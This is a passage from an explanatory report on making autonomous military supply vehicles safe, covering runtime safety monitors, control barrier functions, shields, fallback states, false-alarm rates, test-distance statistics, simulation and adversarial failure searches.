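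Reporting has improved since the AI Arena experiment. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) still uses a combined score for training but also reports how often policies broke the safety rules in separate test runs. Shmueli and Shperberg report casualties and victories separately, and Zheng and colleagues also report how often both goals are met.

### Setting the numbers for a real vehicle

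For a combat vehicle, a limit on safety violations is probably a better starting point than a penalty for them. An official can understand and approve "at most one allied vehicle hit per 1,000 missions", but can't interpret a penalty of 0.3 without seeing the rest of the score. Engineers can still add a penalty for violations below the limit. Rivera and colleagues describe this kind of preference for property damage, where some damage is tolerable, less is better, and damage above a limit is unacceptable. They consider training systems to follow such preferences an open research problem.

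The limit also has to apply to something that matters to the people at risk. A limit on the average would suit an army that wants to predict its total losses over a year, but a squad that works beside the same vehicle every day has more reason to care about the worst missions. Setting a meaningful limit on the worst missions requires enough test runs to observe them, so the choice of limit partly determines how much testing the programme needs.

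*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, 2025) presents a process for evaluating the safety and robustness of the resulting policies. The US Army is funding the work under a contract that covers safety-critical uses in armaments. The process includes a version of STPA for reinforcement learning, but analysts still have to divide the policy's task into subtasks by hand. For the supply vehicle, they might choose following, stopping and reversing. A learned policy has no such internal divisions, so separate analyses of these subtasks could miss a dangerous manoeuvre that begins as following and ends as reversing.

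## What keeps the vehicle within safe limits when its software is wrong?

Training can't rule out a dangerous command, so engineers add runtime assurance. This is a simpler, trusted part of the system that monitors the main software as it runs and overrides it when the vehicle nears a safety limit.

The best-known example is Auto GCAS, an onboard system that protects human pilots by taking control when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled it level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the desert. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to introduce a design that works the same way whether the main controller is a pilot or a neural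 network.

### How a monitor takes over

In the supply vehicle, the main controller would be the planner, which may be a learned component. A monitor reads the vehicle's speed, its surroundings and the planner's latest command. A backup controller does one simple thing reliably, such as braking in a straight line. A switching rule determines which controller's commands reach the wheels.

Several times a second, the monitor predicts what would happen if the vehicle obeyed the planner for one more cycle and the backup controller then took over. If the vehicle would still stop short of everyone, the planner's command goes through. If not, the backup controller takes over immediately. The switch has to happen while recovery is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it.

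The main advantage is that engineers only have to verify the monitor, the backup controller and the switch, so they can retrain the planner every week without repeating that work. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. The Department of Defense recommends the method for testing too, because testers can try bolder behaviour when a reliable backup will take over. But the department describes finding the safety boundary and checking it in real time as a significant challenge. For the supply vehicle, the boundary depends at least on speed, slope, grip, load and the position of every person nearby.

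Designers also have to decide when the planner gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the danger has passed, it may repeat the same command, making the vehicle lurch between driving and braking. Designers can instead keep the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as an operator's approval, but then the vehicle may stand still for a long time.

### Correcting a single command

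A monitor can also adjust the planner's command by just enough to keep the vehicle safe. Engineers often do this with a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the vehicle is safe and reaches zero at the limit. For the supply vehicle, h can be the distance left over after braking:

h = d − 3 − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance in metres to a person ahead, 3 metres is the gap the vehicle must keep, v is its speed and a is the deceleration its brakes can reliably provide. This is the earlier stopping-distance formula without the reaction delay, which a real design would include. Every command must then satisfy

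dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the simplest choice, α(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant. The vehicle may use up its spare distance quickly when it has plenty, but only slowly when it has little. At h = 0 it may not use up any more, so h never becomes negative.

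If the person is standing still, d shrinks at the rate v. With u as the commanded acceleration, dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Substituting this into the condition and solving for u gives the highest acceleration the filter will allow:

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

Suppose the vehicle is moving at 2 metres per second, 5 metres from a soldier. Its brakes can slow it at 2 m/s², and γ is 1 per second. The braking distance is 1 metre, so h is 1 metre. The planner has lost track of the soldier and commands a steady speed, u = 0. The limit on u is 2 × (1/2 − 1) = −1 m/s², so the filter changes the command from 0 to −1, which is half of full braking. At 7 metres the limit would have been +1, and the filter would have left the planner's command unchanged.

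A monitor that only switches would wait until the vehicle was 4 metres away and then brake fully. At this speed, the filter starts slowing the vehicle from 6 metres away, or from 8 metres if γ is 0.5. A lower γ makes the ride smoother and more cautious but leaves the vehicle in the open for longer.

This guarantee holds only if the soldier stands still. If he walks towards the vehicle at 1.5 metres per second, the same calculation gives a required deceleration of 2.5 m/s², which is more than the brakes can provide. Designers therefore have to include the fastest plausible approach speed in h from the start, which makes the vehicle keep further away from everybody.

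Real filters usually have to correct steering as well, so they search for the smallest safe change to several commands at once. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Xu, Che and Alrifaee, 2025) describes a filter that did this up to 40 times a second in simulated traffic. That is fast enough for most driving, but the filter kept vehicles inside known road boundaries, which the supply vehicle doesn't have.

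### Shields and emergency stops

Reinforcement learning researchers often use "shield" for a monitor that overrides a learned policy, particularly during training. A shield can be a simple rule. In TanksWorld, for example, it could block the command to fire whenever an allied or neutral tank is within five degrees of the line of fire. Unlike a penalty in the training score, this rule applies to every shot, and an official can read it and decide whether five degrees is enough.

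A rule like this suits yes-or-no decisions such as firing, whereas a barrier function suits braking, where the right correction depends on speed and distance. A shield covers only the dangers that someone thought of. The five-degree rule, for example, does not stop a tank from driving into a teammate's line of fire. If the shield is active throughout training, the policy never experiences the consequences of unsafe shots and may never learn to avoid them, which would make it dangerous if the shield failed. Engineers can reduce this risk by deducting points each time the shield intervenes.

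An even simpler safeguard is an emergency stop, which cuts the drive power and applies the brakes regardless of what the planner was trying to do. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a software version for a small wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. A separate program reads the laser scanner and requests a stop when anything comes within 5 centimetres. Another piece of software then replaces every driving command with zero. They proved mathematically that this replacement always happens after a stop request. They also proved that the safety program eventually registers a stop after detecting an obstacle, but their tool could not check how soon.

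The robot stopped correctly every time in the laboratory, even when the researchers moved cones and barrels into its path. But a fixed distance works only at low speed. A vehicle braking at 2 m/s² can stop within 5 centimetres only if it is travelling at about 0.45 metres per second or less, and the supply vehicle moves several times faster. The stop also blocks commands to reverse, so a robot that halts beside a wall could stay there until someone frees it. Benjumea and colleagues point out that stopping does not guarantee safety, for example if the robot halts near a hazard.

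Underhill and colleagues also try to separate safety from development in off-road vehicles. They want functional safety, meaning protection that works correctly when something else fails, while developers keep changing the driving software rapidly. Much of that software is open source, so an army could not easily vouch for all of it. However, an emergency stop works only if the brakes respond, so Fratrik lists the reliable execution of vehicle commands as a separate safeguard.

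### Fallback states for combat

Hobbs and colleagues note that a backup controller can stop a ground vehicle in a safe place or make an aeroplane circle. Under fire there may be no safe place to stop, so the supply vehicle's designers might start with these fallback states.

| Event | Fallback state | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No radio contact for a minute | Go back along its own tracks to the last place with contact | Other soldiers may be following behind it |
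| Satellite position lost or implausible | Slow to walking pace and follow the squad by camera and laser scanner | It may stray off approved ground |
| Person in the path | Brake, then wait or back away until the ground ahead is clear | It may be standing in view of the enemy |
| Enemy fire | Drive to the nearest cover on the map, still braking for people | Soldiers may be lying in the same cover |

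Civilian vehicles are easier to keep within safe limits. Muthusamy, in *Hybrid Safety Framework for Autonomous Off-Highway Vehicles*, proposes switching to a safe state when the vehicle loses power or communication, or when its sensors deteriorate. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested parcel-delivery vehicles with a monitor that can hand control to a remote safety driver. A remote driver is a sensible fallback in a town, but requires a radio link, which is what an enemy is most likely to attack.

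Several events may also happen together. A jammer can block both radio and satellite navigation just before an ambush, and the vehicle would then have to find its way back using its wheel counters and laser scanner. The table therefore needs an order of priority, which should not be left to a programmer. If the table ranks a person in the path above enemy fire, the vehicle will brake for a wounded soldier while someone is shooting at it. If it ranks enemy fire higher, the vehicle may run the soldier over to save its load.

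The designers have to propose the entries during development, because someone must build and test each manoeuvre. The official who accepts the vehicle's risk should approve the entries and their priorities, together with the users' representative, before anyone works near the vehicle. Before each mission, the commander could choose among the approved entries, because the commander may be the only person who knows, for instance, that a second squad will be coming up the same track, which would make going back dangerous. Once the vehicle is moving, its software has to recognise the event and apply the entry, unless an operator still has contact and overrides it.

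Frederick (2024) observes in *A Safety Reasoning Copilot Design for Future Uncrewed Ground Vehicles (UGVs)* that direct human control, on board or by radio, is still the expected way to ensure safety in congested terrain. A fallback table has to cover times when that control is unavailable, so testers should try every entry with the operator's link switched off.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the monitor on a larger supply vehicle stops it without good reason once every 10 kilometres on average, and its route is 60 kilometres long. It will make six false stops on an average trip. If the stops are independent of each other, the chance of a trip without any is

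P(no false stop) = e^(−60/10) = e^(−6) ≈ 0.25%

or about one trip in 400. For a 90 per cent chance of a trip with no false stops, the monitor could make only one every 570 kilometres.

This is a demanding standard for a person-detector. At 20 km/h the trip takes three hours, and a camera taking ten images a second produces 108,000 images. Six false stops per trip is one for every 18,000 images. To meet the 90 per cent standard, the detector could wrongly trigger the brakes on only about one image in a million. Designers could require a detection in two successive images before braking, but this adds a tenth of a second to the reaction time, and a bush that looks like a person in one image will probably look like one in the next.

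The false stops are unlikely to be independent, which changes the chance of a trip without any but not the average number per trip. If they all happen in tall grass, and only one route in four has any, then three trips in four will have no false stops and the rest will average 24. A commander might prefer this because they can plan around a known bad route, but a unit that has to cross the grass would find the vehicle almost useless.

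People also stop using protection that gets in their way. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot predicted that a single unnecessary pull-up would make pilots switch the system off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that the system should intervene no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can also select a lower level of protection for low flying, or turn the system off.

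An army could offer similar settings on a supply vehicle, but a squad leader who turns off braking for people also endangers anyone lying in the grass, whereas a pilot who turns off Auto GCAS mainly risks himself and his aircraft. If soldiers need an off switch to get the vehicle out of an ambush, it would be safer if the braking came back on automatically after a minute or two and the vehicle were limited to a low speed until then.

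### Measured effects on safety and performance

Two safety filters can prevent crashes equally well but affect the mission very differently. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compared filters on small simulated racing cars, with 1,000 races for each filter. One filter was designed only to avoid crashes, while another also took into account whether the car could get ahead of its opponent and stay there.

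| Filter | Races without a safety failure | Overtakes per race | Time for two laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids crashes only | 98.2% | 1.0 | 111 s |
| Also considers getting and staying ahead | 98.0% | 9.6 | 97 s |

The difference in safety is well within the margin of error, but the first car usually stayed stuck behind a slower one. A third filter, which accounted for getting ahead but not staying there, kept only 57 per cent of races safe. Adding the mission to a safety filter can therefore help a great deal or do serious damage, depending on how designers define the mission. The supply vehicle would be similarly stuck if it waited behind a bush while the squad walked away.

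Filters also work on real machines. *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024) describes a forest test in which an operator deliberately steered a robot at tree trunks and foliage, and the filter slowed it and turned it aside. This is encouraging for off-road use, though a combat vehicle sometimes needs to drive through foliage. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) describes a test in which a professional driver tried to force a full-size electric car out of a marked corridor on a closed test area, at speeds of up to 75 km/h. The filter changed 84 per cent of the driver's commands while the car was moving, and near the boundary it often steered the opposite way. A filter would intervene far less with a reasonable planner, but the test shows how completely it can take over. That much control would be alarming if the filter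 mistook a shadow for a wall.

In *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*, Genin, Dietrich and colleagues (2023) tested a backup controller that intervenes only when few safe actions remain. Their main planner combined progress, smoothness and distance from obstacles in one score, so it sometimes reduced its safety margin to improve performance. The backup significantly reduced collisions in difficult simulations, and the team also ran it on a one-fifth-scale vehicle.

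The strongest off-road evidence concerns a safety limit inside the planner. This is not runtime assurance, because no separate part of the system enforces the limit. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy*, Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a Polaris MRZR, a light military off-road vehicle, from rolling over. Their planner estimates how much more energy would tip the vehicle, so it can let a wheel leave the ground if the vehicle will come back down. In 9,900 simulated runs at 5 to 10 metres per second, they compared it with a planner that limits sideways acceleration.

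The vehicle rolled over less often with the new planner wherever there was a clear difference. It also completed the route more often in 52 per cent of the comparisons and less often in 8 per cent, so the added safety did not reduce mobility overall. In 24 physical runs with each planner, at up to 5.5 metres per second, the new one never failed. The older one failed once, when the vehicle slid towards some trees and the safety driver took over, but a difference of one failure could easily be chance.

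In the physical runs, the older planner's rollover limit was 5.0 m/s² of sideways acceleration, but with a friction coefficient of 0.4 the tyres could produce only about 3.9 m/s². The vehicle would slide before reaching the limit, so the check could never intervene, even though rough ground could still tip the vehicle over. Testers should confirm that a monitor can trigger in the conditions where they rely on it.

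Baxter and colleagues gave both planners an accurate map and precise positioning, held the speed constant and did not model uncertainty about grip. No comparable test has yet measured both accidents and completed missions for full-size vehicles in rough country, with and without a separate monitor.

### When the monitor shares the planner's blind spot

The most serious objection to runtime assurance is that the monitor often relies on the same flawed sensing as the software it checks. In the earlier scenario, the mapping software deleted a soldier lying in the grass and kept only a second soldier, 40 metres ahead. If the barrier filter uses that map, it calculates h from the second soldier alone. At 2 metres per second, it finds 36 metres of spare distance and lets the vehicle drive on. The mathematics is correct, but its guarantee covers only people on the map, so the vehicle could still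 hit the soldier in the grass.

Auto GCAS largely avoids this problem because it compares the aircraft's path with a stored map of the terrain. Soldiers move, unlike terrain, so its success on the F-16 is weak evidence that a similar monitor would protect people on foot. Safe-ROS is closer to the supply vehicle's situation. Its safety program shares a laser scanner and a computer with the navigation software, and Benjumea and colleagues say a final version should have separate ones.

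Separate sensors are the most direct remedy. A radar or a contact switch on the bumper may detect someone whom the camera missed, though mud or thick grass can defeat more than one sensor at once. Extra sensors also add false alarms. If two detectors each cause a false stop every 10 kilometres on average, and either can stop the vehicle, false stops on the 60-kilometre route rise from six to 12. Requiring both to agree would remove most false stops, but then the vehicle would not stop for anyone whom either detector missed.

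Designers can also add margins for uncertainty. In the barrier example, suppose the distance could be wrong by half a metre and the brakes might provide only 1.5 m/s². Allowing for both cuts the spare distance from 1 metre to about 0.2, and the filter orders almost full braking instead of half. Margins work well for errors whose size engineers can estimate, but they don't protect a soldier who isn't on the map unless the monitor treats ground it cannot see as occupied. That would make the vehicle very slow in woodland.

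The remaining option is to narrow the conditions in which the vehicle operates. An army could keep it out of tall grass, or have a soldier walk ahead of it there. The vehicle then has to recognise when it has left those conditions or when its sensors have stopped working properly. Hobbs and colleagues describe simple checks for missing signals and implausible values. When such a check finds a fault, Auto GCAS does not intervene and leaves the flying to the pilot. An uncrewed vehicle has no pilot, so a fault in the monitor has to trigger its own fallback state.

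These checks are designed mainly for accidental faults, but an enemy can feed a sensor plausible false data. The University of Michigan's *Vehicle Controls & Behaviors* describes a project, begun in 2025 with the US Army's ground vehicle centre, to detect and diagnose physical and digital attacks on a vehicle's perception. The project also aims to work out how to present threat alerts and possible countermeasures to human operators, who may have only seconds to decide whether to trust an alert.

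## Why is field testing alone not enough, and what can simulation add?

The direct way to measure how often a vehicle fails, with its monitor and fallback states in place, is to drive it and count the failures. This works well for common faults. If a monitor makes a false stop every 10 kilometres, testers will notice on the first morning. But failures that kill people must be far rarer, and the rarer a failure is, the further the vehicle has to drive without one before testers have good evidence that it is that rare.

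### The rule of three

Suppose a vehicle fails λ times per kilometre on average, where a failure is any event the testers have agreed to count, such as hitting a dummy. As with false stops, the chance of driving n kilometres without a failure is e^(−λn). Testers who have seen no failures in n kilometres can't conclude that λ is zero, because a bad vehicle can have a lucky month. They can, however, work out the failure rate at which so much luck would have only a 5 per cent chance:

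e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n after n kilometres without a failure. The table applies this rule to ten vehicles that each drive 100 kilometres a day.

| Claim | Kilometres without a failure | Time for ten vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one failure per 1,000 km | 3,000 | 3 days |
| Fewer than one per 10,000 km | 30,000 | 30 days |
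| Fewer than one per 100,000 km | 300,000 | 300 days |
| Fewer than one per million km | 3,000,000 | 3,000 days |

The test in the last row would take more than eight years, and even that may fall short of what an army needs. The American risk matrix classes a fatal hazard as Remote only if its probability over one vehicle's life is below 0.1 per cent. If a supply vehicle drives 20,000 kilometres in its life, that limit equals one death per 20 million kilometres. To demonstrate this rate, the ten vehicles would have to drive for about 164 years without killing anyone.

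These are also minimum distances. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the 30-day test would have to run for about 47 days. A vehicle that only just meets the limit has a 5 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, it needs a failure rate about 28 times lower than the one the testers want to claim.

Testers can save a lot of driving by staging the dangerous moment. One claim in the supply vehicle's assurance case was that its sensors and mapping software miss or lose no more than one in 2,000 soldiers lying on the ground. By the same rule, supporting that claim takes 6,000 staged encounters with dummies, with no misses. At 50 a day this would take 120 days, which an army could manage. The result would apply only to the kinds of ground, light and posture the testers staged.

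### RAND's figures for road cars

For road cars, the argument goes back to RAND, a US research institute. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. They used the formula

C = 1 − Rⁿ, or n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

where R is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure, n the number of miles and C the level of confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, the answer is 275 million miles without a death, which is the rule of three again. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

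That would only put a ceiling on the death rate. To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, the same cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Less severe events take less driving to assess because they are more common. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars do no worse. Kalra and Paddock also point out that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for components. This would cut the 30,000 kilometres in the table to about 7,000, but a vehicle no better than the limit would then have an even chance of passing.

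Coley, Fulker and McConachie (2019), in *Simulation-Based Autonomous Systems Testing*, extend the argument to defence, where vehicles cost more to run and live ammunition costs far more than fuel. They also criticise measuring testing in miles. A car could drive 8.8 billion miles on well-kept motorways without showing that it can cope with a crowded city.

### What the kilometres assume

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate is constant, that the test routes represent the places where the army will use the vehicle, and that nobody changes the software. All three assumptions are doubtful for a combat vehicle.

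Suppose 29,000 of the 30,000 failure-free kilometres were on dry ground and 1,000 were in mud. For mud alone, the upper limit on the failure rate is one per 333 kilometres. If the army uses the vehicles through a wet winter, the overall limit of one per 10,000 kilometres gives it little assurance. Routes raise a similar problem, because 30,000 kilometres on a 5-kilometre test loop is 6,000 laps of the same ground. *White paper* (2026), on transferring civilian research to defence, argues that laps in ordinary conditions also give no evidence about an active adversary.

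Software updates weaken the calculation most, because the failure-free kilometres were driven by the old version. If developers update the software on ten vehicles every week, each version drives 7,000 kilometres. That distance supports only a claim of at most one failure per 2,300 kilometres, however many months the trial lasts. Testers can count earlier kilometres only if they can argue that the update made nothing worse. That argument may be reasonable for a new menu on the operator's screen, but it is hard to defend for a retrained person-detector, which may miss soldiers it used to recognise.

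Army Times reported in October 2022 that the US Army's robotic combat vehicle programme wanted a way to test the changes between software versions without checking every line of code. Major Cory Wallace, who led the work on requirements, said the Army might certify the vehicles in a virtual environment and require fewer test miles than it does for crewed ones. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Pentagon's operational test office made "weapon systems built to change over time" one of its research priorities.

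### Moving the test indoors

A simulator removes the limit on distance. At 20 km/h, a thousand copies of the vehicle running in real time on a thousand computers would cover three million kilometres in about six days. The rule of three applies to those kilometres too, but the limit it gives is for the simulated vehicle. How well that limit carries over to the real vehicle is a separate question.

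According to *Tailoring the Digital Twin for Autonomous Systems Development and Testing* (Bergin, Carden and colleagues, 2023), testers at the US Army's Aberdeen Test Center were receiving autonomous vehicles only weeks before scheduled demonstrations to soldiers. They did not have time to run the full list of scenarios, so they had to write cautious safety releases for those events. The Pentagon paid about $16 million for a virtual test system, which developers finished in December 2022. The example vehicle is a heavy supply truck that follows a truck with a driver.

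The driving software runs on copies of the truck's computers, or suitable substitutes, while a simulator supplies the sensor data. Testers can drop radio messages, corrupt the laser scanner's readings or put an obstacle in the road, and repeat the same fault at the same moment in every run. When they dropped every message from the leader, the follower briefly came to a complete stop. In another test, they put a real truck on rollers, switched off its sensors and fed it simulated readings, and it braked for a simulated deer.

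Bergin and colleagues cite a study of an earlier vehicle, which estimated that 2.5 hours of simulation would have revealed what took eight to ten weeks to find on the test track, at one-fiftieth of the cost. The estimate was made in retrospect by people who worked on the simulation tool, so the exact ratio deserves some caution. Bergin and colleagues still consider live tests necessary, though fewer of them.

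Testers get more from a simulator by choosing the conditions than by running more kilometres, because most kilometres are uneventful.

### Designed experiments

In a designed experiment, testers vary several conditions according to a plan so they can separate the effect of each. For the supply vehicle, they might choose four kinds of ground, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and four enemy actions: none, radio jamming, false satellite signals and smoke. That gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations. On a range, testers would have to wait for weather such as fog, but in a simulator they could run each combination ten times, 1,920 runs in all, overnight.

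Each further condition multiplies the number of combinations, so testers often settle for a smaller set in which every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. Here, 16 runs cover every pair but only one in 12 of the full combinations. If the vehicle fails only when mud, fog and jamming coincide, the plan has one chance in four of including that case. This is a serious weakness, because Coley and colleagues observe that failures in complex systems typically come from several factors at once, such as bad weather, odd behaviour by someone nearby and a sensor close to its limits. Test coverage is the share of the relevant conditions, or combinations of conditions, that the tests have reached. The Department of Defense lists it, along with test adequacy, among the challenges of testing autonomous systems.

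Testers can also use a designed experiment to find out which part of the vehicle caused a failure. In *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Factors on Obstacle Detection and Avoidance*, Carruth, Goodin and colleagues studied how well a Polaris MRZR, the light off-road vehicle from the rollover experiments, avoided obstacles in rain, in dust and on soft soil. They first compared three perception programs in simulation, keeping the planner and controller the same, and then compared three planners using a single perception program. Finally, they ran the software on a real MRZR, on hard and soft soil, and repeated those tests in the simulator.

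In simulation, Carruth and colleagues knew exactly where every obstacle was, which they could not have known on a range. They could therefore compare the true scene with the laser scanner's points, the map built from those points, and the path planned through the map. When a vehicle hits a post in a real dust cloud, testers can't tell from the collision whether the scanner failed to detect the post or the planner failed to route around it. They also can't make an identical cloud for the next run. Because the choice of simulator affects what they could study, Carruth and colleagues avoided the common ones based on video-game software, which can't reproduce how tyres sink into soft soil or how a laser beam spreads out among leaves.

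### Random variation

When testers don't know which conditions matter, they can have the simulator vary many of them at random, including ones nobody thought important. The Department of Defense recommends a form of this, called domain randomization, in its guidebook.

In *Multifractal Terrain Generation for Evaluating Autonomous Off-Road Ground Vehicles*, Majhor and Bos (2025) used simulation to test how terrain roughness affects a small wheeled robot, the Clearpath Husky. They generated 60 square patches of terrain, 20 at each of three roughness settings. Each patch was about 50 metres on a side and mixed smooth and rough areas. The simulated robot tried to drive 20 randomly placed 35-metre straight lines across each patch, for a total of 1,200 runs. The median success rate fell by 22.5 per cent from the lowest roughness setting to the middle one, and by 25 per cent from the middle to the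 highest.

The Husky drove straight ahead without looking for an easier path, so the experiment measures how difficult the terrain is but not how well a planner copes with it. The experiment is useful because testers can now adjust that difficulty. A success rate from one kind of terrain applies only to that kind, which will always be a problem for an army that tests on a single range.

Random variation is a good way to find fairly common failures, but rare ones take many more runs to find, again because of the rule of three. If the vehicle fails in one run out of 100,000, testers need about 300,000 random runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

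### Searching for the boundary

Testers learn most from runs near the boundary between passing and failing, and little from runs whose outcome is certain. In the earlier example, a soldier drops to the ground ahead of a supply vehicle travelling on wet clay at 5 metres per second. A search for the boundary starts with one distance at which the vehicle hits him and one at which it stops in time, then repeatedly tests the midpoint.

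| Run | Distance to the soldier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 m | Hits him |
| 2 | 10 m | Stops |
| 3 | 6 m | Hits him |
| 4 | 8 m | Stops |
| 5 | 7 m | Stops |
| 6 | 6.5 m | Hits him |

Six runs place the boundary between 6.5 and 7 metres, which agrees with the stopping formula's 6.7 metres. When grip, speed and slope all vary, the boundary becomes a surface, and software has to choose each new run where the result is most uncertain.

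A boundary is easier for a commander to use than a failure rate, because it can be turned into an instruction such as "no closer than 7 metres on wet ground at this speed". But searching by halving the distance works only if there is a single boundary. A learned person-detector might detect a soldier at 12 metres and at 8 but miss him at 10 because of how the grass covers his outline. The search above would never retest 10 metres in different grass, so testers also need some random runs well inside the region that looks safe.

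### An adversary in the simulator

A more aggressive approach is to give a piece of software control over the vehicle's surroundings and reward it when the vehicle does badly. Penning, English and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging High-Fidelity Simulation to Evaluate Autonomy Algorithm Safety*, presented a test environment of this kind for large autonomous vehicles at a US symposium on military ground vehicles. They borrowed the idea from game theory, in which several players each try to maximise their own payoff. In their design the environment is one of the players, and it gains when the vehicle performs poorly. In a simplified form, the software looks for

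e* = the e in E that minimises J(e)

where e is a choice of surroundings, E the set of choices the testers allow, and J(e) the vehicle's score in those surroundings. The work probably grew out of an earlier contract for simulated safety tests of driverless military convoys. The Office of the Secretary of Defense funded that project, according to Energid (2014), the company that won it. James English was its chief technology officer.

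The set E determines whether the search is useful. If the software may drop a boulder one metre in front of a moving truck, it will cause a crash every time and the developers will learn nothing. Researchers who test road cars have the same difficulty with simulated drivers meant to provoke accidents. *AuthSim* describes it as a major challenge to keep such drivers' behaviour rational while still producing collisions efficiently. For a combat vehicle, testers have to decide what a real opponent could do, and they may set the limits too low as easily as too high.

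In *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, Hickey and Vlahopoulos (2026) used a genetic algorithm to search for attacks on satellite positioning that would make a simulated convoy vehicle fail. The vehicle ran the Robotics Technology Kernel, a package of driving software, and followed a leader along a set path. An attack could block the position signal, shift it by a constant amount, or make it drift, and the algorithm chose the timing, length and size of each one. It kept the attacks that caused the most trouble, combined and altered them, and tried again. It also favoured variety so that it would not keep finding the same failure.

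By the last round, the program could make the follower fail with a shift of just 1.1 metres and a drift of 0.1 metres per second. After 30 seconds, that adds up to an error of about 4 metres, which could put a truck in a ditch without being caught by a simple plausibility check. The program found several kinds of failure, including leaving the path and falling far behind the leader, and it found many more failure conditions than random attacks did. According to Hickey and Vlahopoulos, the drift failures resemble behaviour seen in tests with position errors. These results are more useful evidence for a convoy that an enemy will try to mislead than another month of driving without incident.

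The other study has the clearest numbers, though it concerns a commercial truck on a motorway. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of Torc Robotics, which helped fund the work and employs three of the researchers. In every run, another vehicle cut in front of the truck. The researchers added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position and compared three ways of choosing the errors.

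| How the errors were chosen | Runs | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,000 | 0% |
| By an adversary trained with rewards | 300 | 94.6% |
| By a model trained on the most dangerous errors so far | 300 | 3.1% |

The adversary, trained by reinforcement learning, lost points at each moment for implausible errors and lost many more if the run ended without a collision. The size of that final penalty affected the results, as the penalty for a violation does when engineers train a vehicle. In tuning runs, a penalty of 500 produced collisions 45 per cent of the time, while 10,000 produced them 96 per cent of the time but with less plausible errors. The third method started from random errors, kept the 30 per cent that brought the vehicles closest together, trained a model to generate more like them, and repeated the process.

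Both methods also needed 1,000 training runs, which the table leaves out, but they still found collisions where 2,000 random runs had found none. A simple textbook driving model crashed in 40 per cent of random runs, so earlier successes with such models were weak evidence that the methods would work on a commercial planner. Nearly all the adversary's collisions followed a similar pattern. The third method found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and involved more plausible errors. Of its nine collisions, four were beyond the truck's braking ability and the planner was at fault in the other five. Developers can fix only those five by changing the planner. The researchers trained on a single scenario and did not check whether the same errors would cause a collision on a real road.

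### Finding a failure is not measuring its rate

The adversary caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of runs. This figure measures how good the adversary is at causing collisions, not how often the truck would crash when another vehicle cuts in. The 2,000 random runs produced no collisions, which by the rule of three puts the collision rate below 0.15 per cent for errors of the assumed kind. The adversary's rate is more than 600 times higher because the adversary was searching for collisions.

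A vehicle may still be unsafe when an adversarial search finds no failures, because the search may have been weak or may have kept testing similar scenarios. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that searches for individual failures usually cover a limited part of the space in which failures occur. Better coverage is therefore a research aim in itself. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) describes a search that starts from more varied scenarios. On Apollo, an open-source driving system for road cars, it raised the violation rate by up to 27.7 per cent and map coverage by 16.8 per cent over earlier methods. These figures measure the quality of the test, and a developer can't convert them into an accident rate.

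To estimate a rate from deliberately difficult runs, testers can use importance sampling. They make dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than in real use, then give each run a weight that corrects for this:

P(failure) ≈ (1/N) × Σ wᵢfᵢ, with wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs and xᵢ is the set of conditions in run i. Those conditions have probability p in real use and q in the simulator. The term fᵢ is 1 if the vehicle fails in run i and 0 if it doesn't.

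Suppose the supply vehicle has a muddy camera on one mission in 1,000. In the simulator, testers put mud on the camera in half of 1,000 runs. Each muddy run then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each clean run a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If the vehicle fails in 50 of the 500 muddy runs and in none of the clean ones, the estimate is

(50 × 0.002)/1,000 = 0.0001

or one failure in 10,000 missions. With ordinary random runs, testers would need about 500,000 of them to see 50 such failures.

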